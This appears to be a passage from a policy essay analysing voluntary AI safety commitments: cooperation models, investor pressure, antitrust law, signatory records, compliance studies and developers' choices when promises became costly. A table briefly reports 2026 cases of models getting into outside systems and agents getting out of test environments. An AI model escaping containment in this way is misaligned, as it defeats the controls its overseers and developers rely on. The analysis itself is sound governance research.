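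Askell and colleagues use this reasoning to identify five factors that make cooperation on safety more likely. The right-hand column applies them to the example:

| Factor | Meaning | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The firm is more confident that its rival will keep the terms | If its confidence rises from 40% to 60%, it keeps them |
| Shared upside | Both gain more when both keep the terms | If 3 becomes 4, it needs to be only 33% confident |
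| Low exposure | A firm loses less by keeping the terms alone | If 0 becomes 0.5, 33% |
| Low advantage | A firm gains less by exploiting a careful rival | If 2 becomes 1, 33% |
| Shared downside | Both do worse when both break the terms | If 1 becomes 0.5, 33% |

An unexpected cost works in the opposite direction. If it lowers the firm's payoff from keeping the terms by half a unit, the firm needs to be 75% confident in its rival to stay, instead of 50%. A firm that was 60% confident would have stayed before the cost appeared but leaves afterward, though its rival has done nothing wrong. If the rival hears about the cost, it has reason to trust the firm less and may leave first. So the effects of a cost and of rivals' conduct are harder to separate than the simple version of this explanation suggests.

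Askell and colleagues admit that their framework is crude. They treat cooperation as all or nothing, although firms can spend more or less on safety. They assume that firms break agreements on purpose, but firms may fail to foresee the effects of spending too little. They also assume that being first is a large advantage. In many markets latecomers do better, because they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If that is true of AI, a developer gives up less by waiting, and cooperation is easier than any of these models suggests.

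### Pressure from investors

Even a developer that trusts its rivals may have backers who do not. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht made this argument in July 2024, and Gallagher summarises it in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Training a leading model costs billions of dollars, which come from investors and from the companies that supply computing power. These backers will not tolerate promises that reduce their returns, so a developer that insists on keeping them loses its funding and falls behind. The firms that remain at the frontier are those that maximise profit, whatever their founders wanted. Hermle and Leicht therefore expected firms' own safety policies to "easily be discarded once they become inconvenient".

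Gallagher thinks events have proved them right, citing, among other things, Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Investors do have influence over developers. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but took him back within days, after Microsoft had offered jobs to him and his staff. That dispute was not over a particular safety promise, so it is stronger evidence of investors' power than of how they would use it on safety.

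The argument applies most strongly to promises that only one firm keeps. Investors worry mainly that the firm will lose customers to a competitor during a delay, and they lose much less if every competitor accepts the same delay. Some backers also have money in more than one developer. Google and Amazon, for example, have invested in Anthropic while building their own models. If Hermle and Leicht are right, firms can be expected to weaken their unilateral policies sooner than equally demanding promises they share with rivals.

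Investors can also lose heavily from an accident, particularly if it leads to lawsuits or a shutdown. This gives them some reason to pay for safety, but limited liability caps their losses at what they have invested, even if the accident does far more damage than that.

### Few rivals and paying customers

Some conditions in the AI industry favour cooperation. Keohane thought it was easier among a few participants who watch one another. In the table on repeated play, cooperation can survive a 44% chance that any given year is the last, but only a 21% chance if a breach stays hidden for two years. Leaks, departing employees and outside evaluators can reveal breaches sooner, though skipped tests remain hard to detect.

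Customers can help too, if they will pay for safety. After the calls for a slowdown in September 2026, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their models' behaviour because people will never buy a dangerous product (reported in Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*). In the example with six developers, suppose a firm outside the agreement loses 3 in sales. The fourth firm then gets 1.5 outside and 2 inside, so it joins, and so do the fifth and sixth. Any loss above 2.5 would bring in all six.

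Askell and colleagues suggest that companies in some industries, such as pharmaceuticals, don't race one another to the bottom on safety because their failures lead to regulatory penalties, lawsuits and lost customers. But most AI customers cannot judge whether a complex model is safe, just as airline passengers cannot inspect a plane's software. Many likely victims of an unsafe model are also not its customers. A car with faulty brakes endangers pedestrians as well as its driver, and the driver may not pay extra to protect them. A bank might pay more for a model that doesn't leak its data, but it has less reason to pay for one that won't help a stranger build a weapon.

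### Promises that depend on rivals

A firm that fears being the only careful one can make its promise binding only if rivals match it. Suppose all six developers promise to be cautious only as long as the other five are. Each gets a payoff of 5 as a member. If leaving ended the agreement, a firm that left would get nothing, so all six would stay. OpenAI's policy already has a condition like this, which lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

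The threat works only if the other firms would carry it out. If one firm left, the remaining five would each get 3.5 by staying cautious and nothing by stopping, so they would have no reason to stop. A firm that foresaw this would leave and get 7.5. The three-member agreement didn't have this problem, because the two remaining firms would be better off stopping. Conditional promises are therefore most believable when caution is barely worthwhile for the members.

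*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines conditional promises with penalties. In its model, two firms race for a large prize over many rounds. Working safely costs more and is slower. A firm that cuts corners moves 1.5 times as fast in the main example, but it may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. Over time, firms copy the strategies that have earned the most.

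Without commitments, the result depends on the chance of disaster. Below about 33%, the two firms do better overall by taking risks. Above about 78%, they choose safety. In between, both would do better if both chose safety, but they drift towards cutting corners.

Han and colleagues then let the firms promise to work safely, with the promise taking effect only if both make it. If a firm breaks its promise, the other firm or an outside institution slows it down. In the lower part of the middle range, the most successful firms offer to commit, work safely if the other firm also commits, cut corners if it refuses, and punish it if it cheats. Firms that never promised go unpunished, so they are free to take risks when the danger is low, whereas a penalty on all unsafe work would hold them back.

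The result depends on firms being able to punish a cheat without losing much speed themselves. In the favourable case, a firm that punishes a cheat gives up 0.3 of its own speed and takes 1 from the cheat, whose speed drops from 1.5 to 0.5. When the punishing firm loses as much speed as the cheat does, some firms promise safety and cut corners anyway. The White House accord gives its members no way to slow a cheat. Han and colleagues suggest that damage to a firm's public reputation could serve as the punishment, which would again require others to find out about the breach.

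Their model also counts only the firms' own gains and losses. A 30% chance of disaster might be a good gamble for two developers but a terrible one for everyone else, so the finding that firms should sometimes be free to take risks doesn't apply to accidents that hurt the public. The model has only two players, although the researchers expect similar results with more.

### What antitrust law allows

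Section 1 of the Sherman Act is an obstacle for American developers that want to make conditional promises about releases. It forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay new models could count as an agreement to supply less.

Courts condemn some kinds of agreement almost automatically, including those that fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output, as Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. Felstead applies these standards to a scheme from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models until they have adequate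 safeguards. The legal risk depends on how the firms arrange this:

| Design | How it works | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each firm decides alone, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | The firms sign a contract to pause when any of them fails the tests | Considerable; a court might condemn it automatically |
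| Shared auditor | Each firm separately promises the same auditor to pause if its own or another firm's model fails | Uncertain; independent, objective tests would help the firms' defence |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation makes the firms pause | None |

The law thus lets each developer watch the others and decide for itself whether to keep its promise, as players in the repeated game do, because there is no agreement to prosecute. But firms that cannot discuss their terms will find it harder to tell a breach from an honest disagreement. Even a public offer to pause if rivals do the same may be risky, since the Federal Trade Commission has treated public invitations to raise prices together as unlawful in themselves.

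The issue became urgent in September 2026, when Amodei called for rivals to slow down together and said the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The two may have been talking about different things, since Amodei also wanted the firms to agree on a slower pace.

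Later that month, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), a lawsuit accused the four companies of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. This is only an allegation, but it shows why reassurance from officials may not be enough. Private parties bring most American antitrust suits, and they can sue even if the government doesn't object.

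Lawyers disagree about how a joint slowdown would fare in court. Clubic quotes John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who thinks the developers have hurt their legal position by the way they described the slowdown, because antitrust economists look at whether an agreement reduces output before they consider its motives. He says the developers could have presented delayed releases as a side effect of working on common safety procedures. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output in the end and are lawful. Both may be right about different agreements, depending on how narrow the restriction is and how well the firms can document the danger.

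Antitrust law can also stop firms from colluding to limit safety. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to reduce emissions more than the law required, after they had worked together on technology to reduce them. AI developers could face a similar case if they agreed on a common level of testing and promised one another not to exceed it.

Critics who say leading developers use safety to protect their position say the same about the request for an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objects to a few companies with similar commercial interests writing the rules under a waiver. Antitrust officials mostly doubt that developers need an exemption, but the current head of the Justice Department's antitrust division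 has offered to meet any developer with a concern, Mondaq reports.

The law already seems to allow developers quite a lot of cooperation. Felstead thinks they could probably test one another's models, share reports of accidents and near misses, and build models together for safety tests. Courts would probably apply the rule of reason and uphold such projects, as long as the firms did not exchange release dates or pricing plans. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 also bars courts from condemning joint research automatically, and it lets firms that notify the government in advance limit any damages to the actual harm instead of three times that amount. Firms can also ask the Justice Department how it would respond to a planned project.

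The 1993 law doesn't protect agreements to restrict output, so it probably doesn't cover a joint pause. Felstead proposes a narrow exception for temporary, reviewable pauses that respond to a specific danger. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether the law should treat a joint slowdown as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection. Until Congress, the agencies or a court settles the matter, a developer that will hold back a model only if its rivals do must either guess what they will do or persuade the government to order them all to wait.

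## Who signs, who declines, and how far signatories comply

As far as the public record shows, no developer has announced that it was leaving the 2023 White House commitments, the Seoul commitments or the EU code. By December 2026, the sixteen White House signatories and the sixteen original Seoul signatories had spent a combined total of about 94 years in those two agreements, counting each firm's time in each agreement separately. If every firm had a 3% chance of announcing an exit in any given year, the chance of seeing no exits would be about 6%. At 1% a year, that chance would be 39%. Open exit therefore looks uncommon, but the record is too short to show that it almost never happens. The calculation also assumes that firms decide independently, although they may leave together.

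Staying on these lists takes no effort. A firm that lost interest in the 2023 commitments would have trouble finding anyone to notify, because the administration that collected them left office in January 2025. Wang and colleagues note that nobody rescinded the commitments when the executive order was revoked.

### Members that faded away

Two signatories, Inflection and Scale AI, changed so much that they had an obvious occasion to leave. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff, and the rest of the company turned to selling software to businesses. Inflection still signed the Seoul commitments two months later. Scale, a data-labelling company, had joined the White House commitments in September 2023. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of it and hired its chief executive. Neither Inflection nor Scale seems to have announced that its promises had lapsed. The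 sceptics' account explains these two cases well, because a promise to test frontier models doesn't burden a company that builds none, but they don't show that the same account explains OpenAI or Google.

Signatories to the EU code are easier to track because the European Commission keeps a list of them. About 26 tech companies had signed by 1 August 2025 (Euronews, 2025). The Commission's list from that month included two small firms, Accexible and AI Alignment Solutions (European Commission, 2025). By September 2026 the list had 21 companies, plus xAI for one chapter, and no longer included either small firm.

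They may have withdrawn, closed, or found that the AI Act applied to none of the models they sold. If they did withdraw, they avoided the public embarrassment that supposedly keeps firms in. Journalists would notice within hours if Google's name disappeared, but hardly anyone would notice the loss of Accexible, so fear of embarrassment may be a good reason for a famous firm to stay and almost no reason for an obscure one.

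### Who has signed what

The table covers eleven developers and the five main agreements. "No" means only that the firm is missing from the list of signatories.

| Developer | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | EU code 2025 | White House accord 2026 | Paris 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
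| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| IBM | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | Joined later | No | Yes | No |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI have signed all five. Some of the missing signatures are probably not refusals. Mistral AI, a French company, for example, was three months old when the White House gathered its first seven signatories. Others look more deliberate. Microsoft and Amazon attended the ceremony for the 2026 accord but did not sign it, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

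### Two refusals of the EU code

Meta and xAI are the clearest refusers, because each took a public position on the EU code within two weeks of the other. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code, which has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced ones. UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025) summarises the safety chapter's main measures as identifying a model's severe risks and keeping a safety framework up to date. A small company with a modest model can sign the code without promising anything about severe risks, so the Commission's list of signatories overstates how many firms have made safety commitments.

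The European Commission offers signatories of the EU code of practice increased trust, according to its *General FAQ*. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories can also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

Meta refused to sign the code on 18 July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. On 31 July xAI said it would sign only the safety chapter. According to Outlook Business (2025), xAI considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful. Google also had complaints about the code but signed all of it.

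xAI accepted the code's third chapter, on safety, but turned down the other two, so it probably objected more to documenting its models and adopting a copyright policy than to making safety promises. The safety chapter may also have looked like little extra work because xAI had already promised a safety framework at Seoul.

### The Paris declaration

The Paris declaration of 9 November 2026 is less demanding than the EU code, and its signatories overlap only partly with those of the American accord. Besides their promises on disclosure and shutdown, developers agree to support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They only acknowledge the risk of safeguards being removed from open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The signatories together agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format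 and to create a public repository for them.

Sources differ slightly on who signed. The official text from the Government of the Netherlands names nine states and nine companies as of 10 November. Canada's announcement, which Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) relays, omits Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain but adds a tenth company, Japan's Sakana AI, and four civil society organisations. Google, Meta, xAI, Amazon and Nvidia are on neither list. BetaKit also reports that Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments had not signed. The declaration is open to new signatories.

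The French presidency counted executives from seven companies at the meeting, some by video, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). At least two signatory firms therefore had nobody at the discussion. The US Treasury secretary took part, but his government did not sign.

Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the declaration's contents but that it would not work without regulators to follow up.

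### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December 2026, at Buckingham Palace, King Charles III presented ten AI principles named after the Scottish house where he had gathered industry leaders in September. Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) describes them as a voluntary text that participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon helped prepare.

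The principles are very general. AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design" (Associated Press, *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*), and humans should stay in control of it. The most specific passages concern blame and limits. Developers and the companies that deploy their models should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms" (The National, *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology*, 2026). The principles postpone the hardest promises, which are absolute limits on biological weapons, on models that copy themselves and on attacks on critical systems, because these will require an international agreement.

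The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, ran the confidential discussions that produced the principles. It says they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, as IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) reports. Helping to draft the principles and sending someone to their launch also commits a firm less than signing them would. A firm that changed its mind could stop mentioning them.

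Google DeepMind's prominent part in this makes Google's absence from Paris harder to interpret. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis praised the principles at the palace four weeks after the declaration, so Google can't have objected in general to joining rivals in a European statement on AI safety. It may have disliked a particular clause in the Paris text, or its lawyers may have needed more time.

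### Position, exposure or politics

Competitive position does not seem to fully explain why some companies refuse to sign. A company that is trying to catch up has the most to lose from rules that slow it down, and in 2025 Meta and xAI were arguably behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But so were Mistral AI and Cohere, which signed the Seoul commitments, the EU code and the Paris declaration. Meta and xAI also signed the 2026 accord, whose controls would burden a company that is behind as much as one that is ahead.

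Legal exposure fits the dispute over the EU code better, because xAI objected specifically to the chapters on copyright and documentation. Yet firms in similar legal trouble made opposite choices. Authors were suing Anthropic over pirated books when it signed the whole code, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Meta might be wary of European regulators after years of fines, but Google signed even though it had received larger fines.

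Politics best explains the choices of Meta and xAI. Bertuzzi reports that the Trump administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. Both firms stayed out of all or part of the code, joined Trump's accord a year later and, like his government, did not sign the Paris declaration. Politics explains the rest of the table poorly, since most large American developers signed the code despite that criticism, and Anthropic and OpenAI signed both Trump's accord and the Paris declaration.

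With so few firms and agreements, almost any explanation will fit some of the pattern by chance, but Meta's record is suggestive. It signed the three agreements in the table that had no legal backing and included it at launch, and it publicly refused the code, the only one that a regulator enforces. This is roughly what the sceptics would expect of a firm that signs when promises demand little. The firms that accepted the code are evidence against this view, unless the lighter scrutiny was worth more to them than the burden of complying.

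### How Wang and colleagues measured compliance

Membership records show which companies stayed, and the best evidence of what those companies did while they stayed is a study of the 2023 commitments by Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each drawn from a phrase in the original text. One indicator, for example, is whether the company limits access to model weights to the staff who need it. They scored sixteen companies on every indicator, which produced 480 scores.

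The researchers used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them scored each item independently and agreed on 363 of 480 (76%). The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the commitments, which supports the complaint that nobody can say exactly when a firm has broken them.

The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple scored lowest at 13%, though it had joined only five months before the cut-off. No company met all 30 indicators.

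| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and other marks of origin | 4 | 92% | Companies that make no images or audio got full marks |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | All sixteen described their models' capabilities |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their safety teams |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they shared private information with government |
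| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI covered every listed risk |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for outsiders who find flaws | 2 | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

The study is inconsistent about how Palantir, a data-analysis firm, scored on the security of model weights. The text gives Palantir 0%, which makes the average for this commitment 17%, the figure in the study's summary. The detailed tables give it 100%, which raises that average to 23%. The overall average changes only slightly, from 52.7% to 53.3%.

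Watermarking has a larger effect on the average. A company that builds only text models has no images to watermark, so it received all four points without doing anything. Without the four watermarking indicators, the average falls to about 47%. The most common form of compliance was describing what a model can do, which also had the most obvious commercial reward, because a company that has just built a better model wants to publicize its capabilities.

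### Why silence counts as failure

Undocumented work earned no points, so firms that kept very different numbers of promises could get the same score. A firm that kept 24 of the 30 promises but published evidence for only 15 would score 50%, the same as a firm that kept 15 and published evidence for all of them.

Wang and colleagues had sensible reasons for this rule. Each company decides what to publish, so a firm that had kept a promise could raise its score by saying so. The firms had also made their promises in public, partly to increase public trust. But only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. A company may also have a good reason to stay silent about how it protects its model weights, since a detailed account could help a thief, although some firms described such measures in general terms.

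The method can also overstate compliance. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other actions undermined them. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with organisations that fight child abuse, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abusive material. The researchers also couldn't check that companies did what their documents described. A score of 67% therefore means that a firm published acceptable evidence for two-thirds of the indicators, not that it kept at least two-thirds of its promises.

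The firms might have done the same things without the commitments. Wang and colleagues did not score the firms' behavior before July 2023, so the study measures compliance but not depth, meaning how much the commitments changed what the firms did.

### Did the Frontier Model Forum make a difference?

The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum at the end of 2024 had the six highest scores. They averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten. If membership caused this gap, it would be good evidence that belonging to a group changes what firms do.

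Forum membership could plausibly help companies comply. The Forum publishes technical reports that are partly meant to help firms carry out their commitments, and its members can learn from one another how to run a test or write a safety framework. Part of the gap between members and other companies results from how compliance was measured, because one of the indicators is whether a company belongs to a body that shares information on risks, and most of the firms that met it did so through the Forum. Leaving that indicator out narrows the gap only slightly, from about 34 percentage points to 32.

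The Forum's members, however, were unusual before they joined. They build the most advanced models, and the White House wrote the commitments with such firms in mind. They also have more money and larger safety teams than most of the other signatories. Salesforce and Palantir earn much of their revenue from other kinds of software, and a company without a frontier model would find it hard to publish a good account of red-teaming one. A firm that already took safety seriously might also have been more likely to start or join the Forum, in which case that attitude would explain both its membership and its score.

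Early signatories also did better, with companies that signed in July 2023 averaging 69.0% and those that signed that September averaging 44.6%. This adds little to the evidence on Forum membership, because the July group consisted of the six future Forum members and Inflection. Inflection scored 37%, below the September group's average, but it had lost most of its staff nine months before the cut-off, so its score is weak evidence that the Forum mattered and early signing did not.

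A better test would use Amazon and Meta, which joined in May 2024, ten months after the founders. Researchers would score both companies and similar firms that hadn't joined in early 2024 and again a year later. If Amazon's and Meta's scores rose faster, that would suggest joining had a real effect, though two companies are a very small sample.

### Safety frameworks and late reports

Compliance with the Seoul commitments is simpler to check, because signatories promised safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies in March 2025. Ten were among the sixteen original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two, Magic and Nvidia, joined the commitments later. METR's list included no policies from the remaining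 six original signatories: IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute and China's Zhipu.

At least ten of the sixteen signatories published as promised, though they could easily have delayed, and several did so within days of the summit. The timing suggests that the deadline and the expected publicity prompted them. The other six suffered no obvious penalty and remained signatories.

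One of the ten, xAI, had published only a draft. In February 2025 it promised a revised version within three months, but it missed that deadline in May and published the final framework in August. This small episode shows how a company can fulfil a promise late and stay a signatory without anyone having to decide whether it has broken the agreement.

Reports on individual models were often late as well. Four releases from 2025 attracted complaints:

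| Model | Public release | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research, a tool for online research | 2 February | 25 February |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March, as an experimental version | 16 April |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | No separate report; OpenAI said it was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August |

Whether these delays broke a promise depends on the commitment. Firms that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to be open about how they apply their frameworks, but the text sets no deadline for a report on each model. In the 2023 commitments, firms promised a report for every significant new release within scope, which for OpenAI and Google meant models more powerful than the industry's frontier. GPT-4.1 was arguably below that threshold. The delay for Gemini 2.5 Pro is harder to excuse, because the model was one of the strongest available when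 Google released it. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, which Google said it was honouring. The 2023 commitments don't apply to xAI, which never signed them.

A report that arrives three weeks late is much less useful, because by then customers have the model and any danger in it has had time to do harm. All three late reports did eventually appear, some after public criticism. The firms did less than they had led people to expect, but probably more than they would have done without outside scrutiny.

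### Later scores

Nobody seems to have repeated the study by Wang and colleagues with the same 30 indicators, but two later assessments partly overlap with it. One is the AI Safety Index of December 2025, in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, graded eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five, including Meta and xAI, a D or D−. The institute judged safety practice as a whole, so a low grade isn't proof of a broken promise. Its ranking of the American firms agrees with the earlier study, which also placed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ahead of Meta.

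The other assessment is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which shares two researchers with the study by Wang and colleagues. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in December 2025. Part of the fall may come from stricter indicators, so companies did not necessarily become a third less open in those eighteen months. IBM, which was not a member of the Forum, came first with 95 points. A company can evidently be very open about its models without being a member, if openness suits its business.

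### Chinese developers

The seventeen Chinese companies that made their own safety commitments in December 2024 offer another comparison, since they operate under a different government. Only one of them, Zhipu, had signed the Seoul agreement at the summit, and Singer hoped more would join. Common membership would have let Chinese and American firms hold one another to the same text.

The Chinese firms publish little about the safety of their models. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* describes a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models released between 2021 and September 2026 by nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai). Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one at or before launch. The reviewers found no safety disclosure for 813 of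 the models.

These numbers are a poor measure of whether the firms kept their commitments. The review starts almost four years before the firms made them and counts every release, including minor ones. The companies may also have run unpublished tests, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. A fairer comparison would cover only each country's leading models since 2025. Even on that basis, Chinese developers' published testing looks limited, because SemiAnalysis found that none of the major ones had published tests of a frontier text model for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

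The Chinese firms also have a different reason to stay. Their government requires a number of the safeguards that American firms adopt by choice, according to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*. A firm gains nothing by dropping a voluntary promise that repeats a legal duty. But SemiAnalysis notes that China's binding rules mostly govern applications and their effects on users, and don't require developers to assess a frontier model's capabilities. The Chinese commitments on dangerous capabilities go further than the law, so they are the ones that would be tested if they became unexpectedly burdensome.

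## What developers did when safety commitments became expensive

Wang and colleagues' scores mostly reflect ordinary times, when keeping a promise meant publishing a document or running a planned test. Since August 2025, several developers have faced a harder choice because keeping a promise would have delayed a valuable model. None left an agreement over it. Some accepted the delay, one rewrote its promise, and others released their models and argued that their rules allowed it.

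Most of these promises came from the firms' own safety policies, not from joint agreements.

| Case | What the firm had promised | What it had not planned for | What keeping the promise would cost | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, August 2025 | To withhold any model that lies more than half the time in a particular test | A coding model that scored 71.9% | The model's release | Released it |
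| OpenAI, February 2026 | Extra safeguards for models with high cyber capability | A dispute over whether the rule covered its new coding model | More safeguards, or a delay | Released it and read the rule narrowly |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Future safeguards that no firm could build alone | A halt while rivals went on | Rewrote the promise |
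| Anthropic, summer 2026 | To manage severe risks, in general terms | Models that got into outside systems | Suspended tests and some training | Paid |
| OpenAI, August and September 2026 | To manage severe risks, in general terms | Agents that got out of test environments | Interrupted training | Paid |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | To release only models that meet its safety requirements | GPT-6.1 Astra did not meet them | The model's release | Withheld it |
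| Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Security goals that it does not treat as binding | Nothing, by its own account | At least six weeks | Paid |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, since September 2026 | To admit outside evaluators | Nothing yet | Access to secrets | Too early to tell |

### Anthropic's rewritten pledge

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, Anthropic said it would apply a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level, if a model reached a given level of dangerous ability. Level 3, for example, mainly protects against people with modest skills and money who want a model's help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left level 4 and above largely undefined, expecting to know more by the time it needed them.

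Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect that May, described "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company's safeguards would keep the risks acceptable. Its replacement, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 and separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are more ambitious, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

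A promise to delay survives in an appendix about competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
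| A competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic calls a model highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. The appendix doesn't cover the situation the company most feared, in which several firms have such models and at least one is careless, and Anthropic promises no delay in that case. If it justifies going ahead then largely by the risks rivals already pose, it must publish its reasoning and get approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that can appoint most of the board.

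Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a post the same day, writing that its capability thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that a stronger model had been released before they ended. The American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards for later models also looked impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND, for instance, had judged a security standard meant to stop the most capable hackers "currently not possible".

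Anthropic also argued that a pause by one careful firm could make the world less safe, because the firms with the weakest safeguards would set the pace of AI development. Gallagher recounts that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME the company couldn't make promises alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

But Anthropic changed the pledge before it became expensive or could force a halt. The company put its level 3 safeguards in place in May 2025 at what it calls reasonable cost, and it concedes that the situation it describes, a careful firm pausing alone, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic had also warned in earlier versions that it might revise its main commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, so the old pledge was not quite as unconditional as it sounded.

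In an earlier, smaller case, Anthropic promised in 2023 to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic released its first level 3 model in May 2025 without publishing the detailed warning signs that the promise had included. Anthropic replied that it had revised that rule in October 2024 and that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for level 4.

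There is a respectable argument for the rewrite. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not think Anthropic gave in to that pressure, but a firm has a reason not to look very hard for danger if it is penalised for finding it. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, also narrowly favours the rewrite. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow in practice, though it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

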